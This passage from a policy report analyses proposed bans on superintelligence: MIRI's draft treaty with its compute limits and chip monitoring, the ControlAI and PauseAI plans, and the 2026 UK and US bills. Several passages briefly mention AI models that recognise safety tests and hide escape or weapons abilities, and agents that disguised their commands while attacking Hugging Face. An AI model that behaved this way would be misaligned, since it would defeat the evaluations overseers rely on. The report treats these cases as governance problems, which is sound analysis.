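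The proposed limit on training compute is lower than what developers already use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. MIRI set the limit low to leave a margin for better algorithms. It cites as a precedent the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships they already had.

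People could keep using existing models. Developers have released many of these openly, so nobody could recall them. But the draft limits further training of an existing model to 10^23 FLOP. The Technical Body could exempt work it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above the main limit.

MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but it limits training compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. For the same reason, nobody can say where the limit should be. MIRI sets it at 10^24 operations and PauseAI at 10^25. Anthony Aguirre's essay Keep the Future Human gives the example of 10^27, a thousand times MIRI's limit, with a separate cap on the computing speed used to run a model. None of these figures is based on a measurement of where the danger begins. They differ because their proponents want different safety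 margins and would accept different amounts of disruption.

### What a threshold means in chips and days

The H100 is an Nvidia chip that the draft uses as its unit of computing power. At its peak it performs about 10^15 operations a second, but real training rarely keeps a chip fully busy, so 4×10^14 is a reasonable working figure. The time a run takes is the total number of operations divided by the number of chips times that speed. For 16 chips and 10^24 FLOP:

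10^24 ÷ (16 × 4×10^14) ≈ 1.6×10^8 seconds, or about five years

| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP (monitoring starts) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's ban) | Time to 10^25 FLOP (PauseAI's limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 9 months | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 1 month | 9 months |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 1 month |

The draft lets anyone keep a group of up to 16 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. MIRI estimates that 16 chips would reach the banned amount of computation in two years, rather than the five shown in the table, if they used faster, less precise arithmetic and were busy half the time. That is still slow enough to deter most people. The owner of 10,000 chips could pass the same limit in about three days, so enforcing it at large sites depends on how well inspectors know what the chips are doing.

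### Finding the chips and watching them

Governments would have 120 days from the start of the agreement to move every cluster of more than 16 chips into declared facilities. They would also submit a register of the chips' locations, quantities and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Nobody could move chips without two weeks' notice and approval, and broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

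Owners would keep their hardware, though smaller owners might have to send it to a shared facility and use it remotely. Large data centres could stay where they are. The rule would affect more than technology companies, since three ordinary eight-chip servers in one university building would exceed the limit.

New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop producing AI chips. The Council could also cap total yearly production, which would reduce the overhang that critics of a pause worry about.

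Existing chips are harder. An appendix to the draft sets out how quickly MIRI expects authorities to find them.

| Size of cluster, in H100s | When authorities would have registered them | Main ways of finding them |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | Satellite images, electricity use, sales records |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | Sales records, interviews with builders and maintenance staff |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | Wider checks on sales to start-ups and research groups |
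| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | Compulsory reporting, offers to buy the chips, undercover sales |

This timetable conflicts with the 120-day deadline in the articles. By MIRI's estimate, the registers governments submit by then would omit many small clusters. But most chips are in a few very large sites, so authorities would account for most of the world's AI computing power within days.

Inspectors would then have to check what the chips are doing. With 2025 methods, chips must exchange far more data to train a model than to run a finished one (inference). Connecting the chips with slow cables would therefore allow inference but make large training runs impractical. Inspectors could also use cameras, measure power consumption, or repeat a declared job to see whether it gives the same result. If they still could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

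Remote monitoring would be less intrusive, but Scher and Thiergart (2024) found in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal technical methods were not yet feasible. They argue that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for these methods. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that could report reliably on their own use even if a government tried to tamper with them.

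### Where a cheat could hide

MIRI estimates that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China. Just 1,000 of them, 1 percent of the lower figure, could complete a banned training run in a month at a single hidden site. They would draw about 700 kilowatts before cooling, no more than many ordinary factories use. MIRI considers it unclear whether authorities could find sites of this size, and expects sites with fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

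MIRI argues that the danger depends on how many chips are hidden, whatever their share of the total. It therefore disagrees with people who think old chips hardly matter because new ones will soon far outnumber them. To detect secret projects, MIRI relies heavily on the number of people they need, including suppliers, technicians and researchers, any of whom might report them. Its draft would cancel confidentiality agreements that prevented these people from reporting and offer them and their families asylum. That should work fairly well against companies, but it is weaker against a state that can choose loyal staff and threaten their relatives.

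A more serious gap is that the draft would let the United States and China each veto inspections of their own sites. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only if the Council agreed by consensus. MIRI modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council votes to stop it. Under MIRI's fallback, both countries would continue to spy on each other and would receive everything the Technical Body learned. A veto would look suspicious, but the other side would still have to decide how to respond without seeing the site.

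Someone trying to cheat could also spread the work over many small groups of chips. A hundred groups of 16 chips would cost about $50 million and, if they worked together perfectly, reach the banned amount of computation in 18 days. The draft makes this illegal by treating chips that share a job as one cluster wherever they are, but it would be harder to detect than to ban. For now, ordinary internet connections make such training slow, and the draft would forbid research into speeding it up.

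The use of existing models is the weak point that has grown most since MIRI wrote the draft. MIRI thinks checking that nobody is training a new model is much easier than checking that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work, such as AI research. In August 2025 it thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. METR has since reported on how much AI is speeding up AI research. MIRI accepts that once models can do a substantial part of that research, an agreement must control inference as well as training, which would require more invasive measures. Aguirre's example cap on inference, 10^20 operations a second, would still allow about 100,000 H100s to run at full speed, enough for a great many artificial researchers.

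Several methods used together should catch more than any one alone. If five independent methods each had a 40% chance of exposing a hidden site, the site would escape all five about 8% of the time. But a government that falsifies its sales records can also falsify its electricity data, so some methods would fail together. Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), report that researchers still know little about how to combine methods so that they cover each other's weaknesses without creating new ones.

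### Why a fixed limit loosens

As algorithms improve, developers need less computing to reach the same ability. MIRI cites an estimate that the amount needed has fallen threefold each year. If that continued, a legal training run of 10^24 FLOP in 2029 would match one about 81 times as large, or 8×10^25 FLOP, in 2025.

MIRI's proposed limit leaves little margin by this measure. Training DeepSeek-V3 took three times as much compute as the limit allows, so after one year of such progress a developer could legally train an equally capable model. The 16 unmonitored chips would also become a problem, because after four years of progress they could train a model in 22 days that would have taken them five years.

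Governments could respond by lowering the limits threefold each year. After four years the ban would begin at about 1.2×10^22 FLOP, close to where the draft now begins monitoring. The largest group of chips that could go unmonitored would shrink from 16 to a fifth of one chip, which is roughly as powerful as an expensive gaming computer, so inspectors would have to monitor private homes. MIRI doubts this is possible and is sure it isn't desirable.

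This is why MIRI also wants to slow algorithmic progress. Suppose the danger begins at 100 times the present limit. At the historical rate of progress, a fixed limit would keep people safe for just over four years. For the limit to last twenty years, progress would have to stay below about 26% a year. A halt would probably slow research anyway, since researchers could not run large experiments, but nobody knows by how much.

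Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer alone cut the computing needed about sevenfold, as much as nearly two years of ordinary improvement. MIRI notes that steady progress would give governments plenty of warning that the agreement was becoming unsafe, but a jump might give very little. So even a halt that starts before any danger has appeared would later depend on warnings. The Technical Body would look for them by testing whether the medium-sized models that the draft still allows were becoming more capable for the same amount of computing.

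### What the limits on research would cost

Article VIII covers work that would make general AI models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as methods of training across scattered sites and better AI chips. The Technical Body would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Nobody could fund, teach, supervise or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain allowed as long as it did not advance general abilities.

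Each country would need an agency to enforce these rules and penalties strong enough to deter people. American and Chinese officials could interview former AI researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in organisations that seemed risky. MIRI puts the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier work. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a thorough agency would have reason to watch many of them. MIRI suggests incentives as well as punishment, like those offered after the Cold War, when an international centre employed Soviet weapons scientists on peaceful projects so that they would not sell their skills.

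Since 1946, American law has similarly treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such secrecy violates freedom of speech. The draft would raise the same question about a far larger field, in which much of the research is already public. PauseAI also wants limits on publishing training algorithms and suggests enforcing them the way states enforce bans on illegal pornography. Courts can usually recognise illegal pornography by looking at it, but a few lines of mathematics might improve a cancer detector and a dangerous general model equally well, and their author might not know about the second use.

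The limits could also hinder the safety research that a halt is supposed to make time for, because new ways of aligning models are often new ways of training them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as safety research and made chatbots much more useful and popular. Under the draft, anyone who wanted to test a new method of this kind on a medium-sized model would first need to have it on the approved list. The Technical Body could make exceptions for safety work, but it would have to judge whether each method also made models more capable.

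MIRI concedes that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea" but defends it as necessary. It also argues that inspectors in data centres would threaten freedom far less than having no agreement, because it expects that between one and ten people would then control the first superintelligence. This argument is strong for someone who shares that expectation, but someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI is a normal technology would see the draft as creating a large monitoring system to prevent something that was not going to happen.

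### Violations, withdrawal and the end of the halt

Under MIRI's draft, a country that suspected another of cheating would first ask for an explanation. The accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. MIRI chose short deadlines because software spreads quickly, but 10,000 chips could still complete a banned training run in three days, before the answer was due. This gap is acceptable only because MIRI set the limit well below the level where it expects danger, and that margin shrinks as algorithms improve.

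If talks failed, the Council could demand more monitoring, make the country give up its AI hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, Article XII allows what MIRI calls Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The other parties would promise not to retaliate. MIRI cites precedents including Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. MIRI argues that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent and allows the treaty to limit the use of force, for example by banning the taking of territory.

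This article would apply to countries that never signed. MIRI relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, so many states would probably reject that justification. The Council would review each strike afterwards, but if the United States or China carried out the strike, the consensus rule would seem to let that country block a finding against itself.

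Any party could leave with a year's notice, as under many arms treaties. Unusually, it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it could still face Protective Actions afterwards. MIRI acknowledges that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. A country that expelled its inspectors while it still had 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. If the chips and factories had been destroyed, it would need perhaps a decade. MIRI chose not to propose destroying them because it wants people to keep the benefits of existing AI. It suggests milder additions, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips.

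The agreement has no end date, and none of its fifteen articles lists conditions for lifting the ban. MIRI's accompanying paper suggests some, but they would not be binding. Before the ban is lifted, alignment researchers would have solved problems successfully for years, and experts would agree that their methods work for superintelligence. Governments would have strong controls against misuse, and one cautious project would build the system under global monitoring. The Council can amend the text by consensus, so two governments could agree to end the halt at any time, even if other countries or the public objected.

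### How ControlAI and PauseAI would do it

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, published in October 2024, proposes a response to the risk of extinction that is meant to solve the problem for at least twenty years without one country imposing it on the others. The first of the plan's three phases, Phase 0, calls for countries to introduce laws and institutions immediately to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years.

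MIRI's limits mostly concern computing, whereas Phase 0 also prohibits several abilities that a system might need on the way to superintelligence:

- No AI systems may improve other AI systems.
- No AI system may be able to break out of its environment.
- Nobody may build "unbounded" systems, whose abilities their developers cannot limit or predict.
- General intelligence must stay below the level at which a system would outperform people across general tasks.

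These rules cover dangers that a compute limit misses, such as a small model that learns to escape, but they are harder to apply. The rule against AI systems improving other AI systems arguably covers a programmer at an AI company who accepts a suggestion from a coding assistant. A strict reading would ban a common tool, while a loose one would let a company automate nearly all its research as long as a person approved each step. The rule against breaking out requires a test of whether a system could escape, and a model that detected the test might hide the ability.

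*Local Detours on a Narrow Path* argues that the plan might struggle in China because it makes unrealistic assumptions about how a one-party state works. Those assumptions matter more for a plan that begins with national laws than for one that begins with foreign inspectors, because a regulator can do little to restrain a developer if the ruling party wants the work to continue.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, the earlier draft that Miotti co-wrote, includes an emergency hotline, sharing of the benefits from safe AI, and a review conference at least once a year. MIRI's draft has a review conference every three years. In that time, the amount that the same computing can achieve could grow 27-fold, though the Technical Body could propose new limits between conferences.

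PauseAI proposes an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It suggests that developers should need the agency's approval to train any model above about a billion parameters, a thousandth of the size at which PauseAI's ban would apply, and also to release a model. MIRI has no such rule for releases because it tries to prevent dangerous models from existing at all. PauseAI's list of verification methods resembles MIRI's and adds financial intelligence, but gives no deadlines or inspection procedures.

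The two groups disagree more about who should decide. MIRI gives the United States and China vetoes because it thinks no agreement can work without them. According to a mirrored copy of its February 2025 proposal, PauseAI wants a treaty process that no single country can veto. The April 2026 version, as quoted in a third-party database, would also let a large enough coalition of countries block the release of a superhuman system that was already safe, and object to the values its makers had given it. This fits PauseAI's demand for democratic control. MIRI's Council could act much faster, but most of the world would have no vote in it.

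### Turning "superintelligence" into law

Campaigners often define the AI they want to ban by its possible outcomes, such as human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* objects that a law must operate before the harm occurs, because "extinction leaves no survivors to enforce it".

The lawyer recommends banning clear, measurable steps that come earlier, as nuclear treaties do, and imposing strict liability. A company that took a banned step would be guilty whatever its intent, even if its model turned out to be harmless. Ordinary criminal law can tolerate vague wording because a court's mistake there does not end civilisation, but vague wording in an AI ban would let companies comply technically while continuing the work the ban was meant to stop.

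MIRI's definition of superintelligence has part of this problem. It covers any AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". In principle the law could apply before an AI used that ability, but no court could safely test for it. ControlAI's definition, AI more powerful than any nation, is no easier to test. MIRI's draft avoids the need for such a test by presuming that anyone who develops AI beyond its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so a prosecutor needs to prove only the number of operations.

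Gun laws work in a similar way. Americans called the 1994 federal law an assault weapons ban, but its text had to specify details such as magazines holding more than ten rounds, and it let people keep the ones they already had. Lawmakers chose ten because police can check it by counting, although it marks no natural boundary between safe and dangerous magazines.

Every such line misclassifies some cases. A LawAI page, *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, calls this "governance misspecification", meaning that a rule's terms fail to match its purpose, and discusses compute thresholds in these terms.

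| What the law measures | What it would ban needlessly | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | Large models that pose no danger | Small models with better algorithms, or longer use of existing ones |
| Number of chips in one place | University clusters doing harmless work | Hidden chips and many small groups working together |
| Score on a test | Ordinary models that are good at exams | Dangerous skills that the test does not cover, or that a model conceals |
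| Use of AI to improve AI | Everyday programming tools | Automated research that a person nominally approves |
| Type of research | Methods that would also help medicine or safety | New approaches that the list does not mention |

PauseAI's proposal shows how quickly a threshold based on a test score becomes outdated. The mirrored 2025 version replaced "expected to exceed GPT-4" with an expected score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. That is more precise, but models far behind the frontier now score higher, and a high score is weak evidence of whether a model could escape or deceive anyone.

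MIRI has the same difficulty defining "artificial intelligence". It admits that its definition may be too broad and would need refining to clearly exclude spellcheckers. But if the draft covered only today's methods, researchers could switch to a different kind of AI and stay within the law. Lawmakers who proposed bills in 2026 also had to choose between defining AI too broadly and too narrowly.

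Using several measures at once means the law misses fewer dangerous systems but covers more harmless projects. MIRI proposes exemptions for the harmless projects and would let the Technical Body revise the limits as the technology changes. This would make the law more accurate but less predictable. A laboratory planning a two-year project could not be sure the work would still be legal when it finished, and companies and governments would constantly press officials for exemptions.

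## How the groups campaign, and the bills of 2026

ControlAI, PauseAI and MIRI campaign for government action in different ways. ControlAI briefs lawmakers one at a time and asks each to commit publicly. PauseAI organises volunteers to march and write to their representatives. MIRI publishes its whole argument and relies on people finding it convincing. In September 2026, lawmakers in London and Washington introduced bills to ban superintelligence, and ControlAI was involved in both.

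### Briefing lawmakers one by one

ControlAI calls its method the Direct Institutional Plan. Its staff draft policies against superintelligence and the technologies that might lead to it, then try to brief everyone who takes part in democratic decisions, including lawmakers, civil servants and journalists. They ask each person to take a public position, and later ask supporters to speak out and eventually to act in parliament.

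The plan is based on the assumption that ignorance is the main obstacle. In a March 2026 post signed Andrea (2026), Miotti argues that most decision-makers have never heard that superintelligence might cause extinction, and that no country will make the real sacrifices needed to prevent it until its leaders believe in that risk. Once enough countries take the danger as seriously as nuclear war, he expects them to pass national bans and then agree on inspections and sanctions, as they have against the spread of nuclear weapons. Middle powers, as well as superpowers, could join such a coalition, which helps explain why ControlAI works in Canada and Germany.

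ControlAI's first impact report covers December 2024 to January 2026. In that time a staff of fewer than 15 briefed over 200 parliamentarians, and more than 110 British lawmakers came to support the campaign. By March the number briefed had risen to 279. The table gives the latest figures for each country.

| Country | Staff on the work | People briefed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | About 3 | More than 160 meetings by May 2026 | 125 signatories, two House of Lords debates, an amendment and a bill |
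| US | About 1.2 | 18 members of Congress, and staff in over 90 offices, in about nine months | Advice on the Sanders bill |
| Canada | 1 | 100 lawmakers in about nine months | Parliamentary hearings on superintelligence |
| Germany | 1 | No separate total; with Canada, over 100 by March 2026 | Nothing reported so far |

The 125 British signatories have agreed to less than a ban. They ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems. Their statement also notes that experts want the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, and says superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". A politician who favoured if-then rules and opposed any halt could sign it without contradiction, so the signatures show concern about superintelligence rather than support for prohibiting it.

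ControlAI says that roughly half the politicians who had not already backed the campaign did so after a meeting. That is a high rate, but politicians who agree to a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the email. Even if all 160 meetings had been with politicians who had not yet signed, that rate would have produced only about 78 of the 125 supporters, so dozens probably signed without a meeting.

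The campaign first attempted legislation on 18 March 2026, when a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted it with ControlAI's input, and 11 other MPs co-sponsored it. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as one likely to disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale. The minister would also have to report on what might cause such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. The shutdown power is close to the off-switch MIRI has asked for.

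### How ControlAI compares with other British campaigns

On the Effective Altruism Forum, the user lgonza (2026) and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight British campaigns that varied in method, size and subject. They recorded how many supporters each campaign had recruited, how long that took, how many staff it had and what advantages it started with. They concluded that ControlAI was at or near the top for speed and had used fewer resources than any comparable campaign.

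Six of the eight recruited members of parliament. The monthly rates below follow from the totals in the comparison.

| Campaign | Supporters | Time taken | Supporters per month | What supporters did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 | Signed a motion for a climate law |
| ControlAI, including devolved legislatures | 125 | 16 months | 7.8 | Signed the statement on superintelligence |
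| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | 12 months | 7.3 | Backed a referendum on EU membership |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 MPs and peers | 16 months | 5.8 | Signed the same statement |
| Zero Hour | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 3.7 | Backed a climate and nature bill |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 | 3 years | 1.4 | Signed letters against net zero policies |
| Results UK | Over 375 | 40 years | 0.8 | Joined parliamentary groups |
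| Conservative Environment Network | Over 130 at its peak | 15 years | 0.7 | Affiliated with broad principles |

The other two campaigns recruited different people. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months, and Greenpeace collected pledges from over 223,000 voters.

ControlAI's speed looks less unusual when only MPs are counted. Its Westminster supporters are split almost equally between the two houses, so it had recruited about 46 MPs in 16 months, or roughly three a month, while the People's Pledge recruited more than seven a month. But the People's Pledge had a wealthy chairman, a sympathetic press and Boris Johnson's signature within ten days, and most of the public already wanted a referendum. ControlAI began with no parliamentary contacts and a subject few politicians had heard of, so its three MPs a month may well be the more impressive result.

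The claim about efficiency is also less clear than it seems. ControlAI gained about 31 supporters per year of work by a parliamentary specialist. Zero Hour, which had one or two such specialists, gained between 22 and 45, although it could also call on about 75,000 registered supporters to press MPs. The Big Ask gained between 6 and 12.

The comparison is not independent of ControlAI. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that works with ControlAI. They disclose this, and that they gave ControlAI a chance to comment on the draft. ControlAI staff supplied some of the data. The authors recommend that donors give ControlAI more money, but the figures support this only if signatures eventually lead to laws.

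The Big Ask led to a climate bill, which appeared in the government's programme 18 months after the campaign began and became the Climate Change Act in 2008. The People's Pledge helped bring about a referendum, which the authors admit was a much bigger success than anything ControlAI has achieved. In 2005, most people in Britain already accepted that climate change was real, so the Big Ask had to win support only for the remedy, while ControlAI also has to persuade people of the danger.

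The same post reports that British ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI policy, Google and DeepMind had 37 meetings, while everyone from outside the industry had 28 between them. According to the post, the figures are not directly comparable, because companies court ministers while ControlAI has concentrated on ordinary members of parliament. Those members can raise the subject in parliament, but the government largely controls which bills get enough time to pass, and its ministers have been meeting ControlAI's opponents.

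### PauseAI and protest

PauseAI hopes to influence governments by getting many people to take part. Da Rui and Fournes argue that safety work needs a social movement behind it, and the group's volunteers supply one by protesting and contacting their representatives. They marched in London in February 2026, and another march there is due in November. Stop the AI Race, a separate campaign, is holding rallies ahead of the November summit of APEC, the forum of Asia-Pacific economies.

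A march can work like Yudkowsky's fire alarm by showing people who are privately worried that others are worried too. But a small march about the end of humanity may suggest to passers-by and politicians that hardly anyone takes the danger seriously.

Turnout is hard to achieve because people usually march about something that has already happened to them or to someone they can picture, and superintelligence has not yet harmed anyone. PauseAI's central belief is that governments must act before the harm occurs, which makes protest harder for it to use. Supporters of any protest can reasonably think that one more person in the crowd will make no difference, but this matters more when the harm still seems theoretical.

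Campaigns to write to British politicians have had mixed results. ControlAI's UK subscribers have sent politicians over 10,000 emails, and lgonza estimates that these alone produced five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Greenpeace's campaign had 2,500 trained volunteers and knocked on 50,000 doors, but sent only about 10,000 emails to candidates. The Big Ask got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs about one specific law, and the law passed.

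Those results suggest that public pressure works when it is very large and makes a precise demand. PauseAI has a precise demand but does not yet have enough supporters. The briefings and marches may help each other, though, since an MP who has heard the argument from ControlAI is more likely to take a constituent's letter seriously.

### MIRI and the plain statement of its view

MIRI campaigns by saying in public exactly what it believes. It does not ask for a modest first step in the hope of getting more later, although it describes the off-switch as a useful smaller measure. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, was its largest attempt to reach the general public. The book became a New York Times bestseller and brought an argument that had circulated mostly on specialist forums to ordinary bookshops.

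Reviewers of MIRI's book were divided, and critics such as Collier and Kraus found gaps in its reasoning. MIRI's approach is vulnerable to that sort of criticism because the book's remedy makes sense only to readers who accept nearly all of its reasoning. A politician can sign ControlAI's British statement without accepting that everyone will die.

The advantage is that people who do accept it know what they are agreeing to. A lawmaker who has backed "binding regulation" may stop pushing once the government offers some, but one convinced by the book will not think outside audits are enough. MIRI also won't have to explain later why it first asked for less than it thought necessary.

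MIRI's policy staff work on the details that the book leaves out, including the draft treaty, and give evidence to politicians. Bourgon testified at the Canadian hearings, as did Miotti and Connor Leahy, who now directs ControlAI's American work. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also testified. Andrea credits ControlAI's briefings for those hearings. If that is right, ControlAI's contacts gave MIRI a chance to put its fuller case to a parliament.

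### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) on 23 September 2026. When Sanders announced the plan on 3 September, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

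The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence and temporarily pause work on less powerful advanced systems. The ban and the pause use different definitions, and the one for the ban changed within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar released with the announcement, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By the time they introduced the bill, the system had to exceed human performance across most domains, according to their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

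The change matters because the first version might have banned products already on sale. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement, and its president said the model might be powerful enough to count as AGI. A prosecutor could have argued that it matches people across a broad range of tasks. The later wording sets a higher threshold, but a court would still have to decide which domains to count and which people to compare the system with.

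Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. No court could safely test whether a system has that ability, and the similar wording in MIRI's draft treaty has the same problem. The bill's practical effect therefore comes mostly from its other provisions.

### The pause and what would follow it

Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause applies to systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. PauseAI proposed the same limit in 2024, and it is ten times the limit in MIRI's draft. The pause would begin immediately and stop new work at the frontier, where companies passed this limit some time ago. Most smaller developers could continue, and Casar has stressed that the bill would not pause all AI.

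Under the bill, the pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. PauseAI would instead keep a pause in place until people knew how to make powerful models safe. A government in a hurry could meet the bill's condition quickly with a small staff and weak rules. A hostile Congress could also prolong the pause for years by refusing to fund the department, whether or not anyone had learned to build safe systems.

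After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A board of scientists would advise the department, which would monitor advanced systems from development to use. Reviewing the plans this early could stop some dangerous work before it starts, which answers Westover and Sheffield's objection that thieves could steal a model before anyone applied to release it.

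The bill also bans systems with what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. Casar said the bill was aimed at recursive self-improvement in particular, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The department would supervise companies as they removed dangerous abilities, and would oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

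These rules come closest to what the advocates want because they take effect before a system is superintelligent, but they are also the hardest to apply. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face disguised their commands, so a strict reading of the rule on deception might ban models that companies already use. On a loose reading, regulators would act only on deception caught in a test, and a model that recognised the test might pass. They would face the same problem with a model that hid its knowledge of weapons.

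Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as a forced dissolution that cancels the company's charter and permanently ends its business. Ordinary fines might not deter a company that expected to earn hundreds of billions of dollars from being first, but the threat of prison might deter the people who decide whether to train a model, because they would serve the sentence themselves.

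The bill would also commit the United States to seek a worldwide ban through treaties, cooperation with allies, and export controls. But the domestic pause would begin without waiting for a treaty. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, object to pausing before a treaty is in place.

### Who supports the bill, and where it stands

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz, who said he was not speaking for his employer, thought the most likely result of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). These employees know the work directly and have some reason to fear for their careers,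 but they represent a small part of the companies' staff.

Some people who worry about superintelligence withheld their support. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but said "a more measured approach is necessary". Three weeks earlier, he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi to end the race, so his disagreement with the sponsors is more about the remedy than the danger.

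The bill is in committee, and the Los Angeles Times considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-majority Congress. It will lapse if it has not passed when the next Congress begins. Sanders intends to reintroduce it in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, and he and Casar want it to be a priority for Democrats if the party wins both houses in November. Until then, the bill's main effect may be to show other politicians that they can propose a ban without ending their careers.

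### The British bill

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September, two weeks before the American bill. He said it was the first bill in any G7 parliament to seek a ban on superintelligence. Some press reports call it the Artificial Superintelligence Bill.

The bill would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligent systems in the UK. It defines them as systems that could leave the state's authorities powerless, according to the Turkish news site Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*. That definition is close to ControlAI's and just as hard to test, so the bill would also let the government monitor and restrict possible "precursors" of superintelligence. How strict the bill was in practice would depend on how ministers used those powers. It would also require the government to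 seek a worldwide treaty.

On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, once head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians signed. They also asked Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 next year to build "a coalition of the willing" for an international agreement.

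This letter asks for much more than the statement with 125 signatures. If everyone who signed the letter had come from the 93 Westminster supporters ControlAI had in May, about three quarters of those supporters would have moved from supporting regulation to supporting a ban in four months. Some signatories were probably new supporters, so the true share is likely lower, but it would still mean that many politicians were willing to go further when asked.

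The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Sobel had used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an ordinary MP make a short speech in favour of a new law but guarantees no further time for it. Parliament has scheduled the second reading, the first full debate on the bill's principles, for 13 November. Without the government's help, the bill has very little chance of becoming law.

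### What the campaigns caused, and what the summer caused

Some of the results came before the summer's incidents, so they cannot be due to them. ControlAI had its 125 signatories, the two Lords debates, the Canadian hearings and the March amendment before the attack on Hugging Face. Models were improving throughout, and the Statement on Superintelligence appeared in October 2025, so general concern about AI may have made politicians easier to persuade. But ControlAI approached politicians who had not raised the subject themselves, many signed soon after a briefing, and it is hard to see who else would have collected those signatures.

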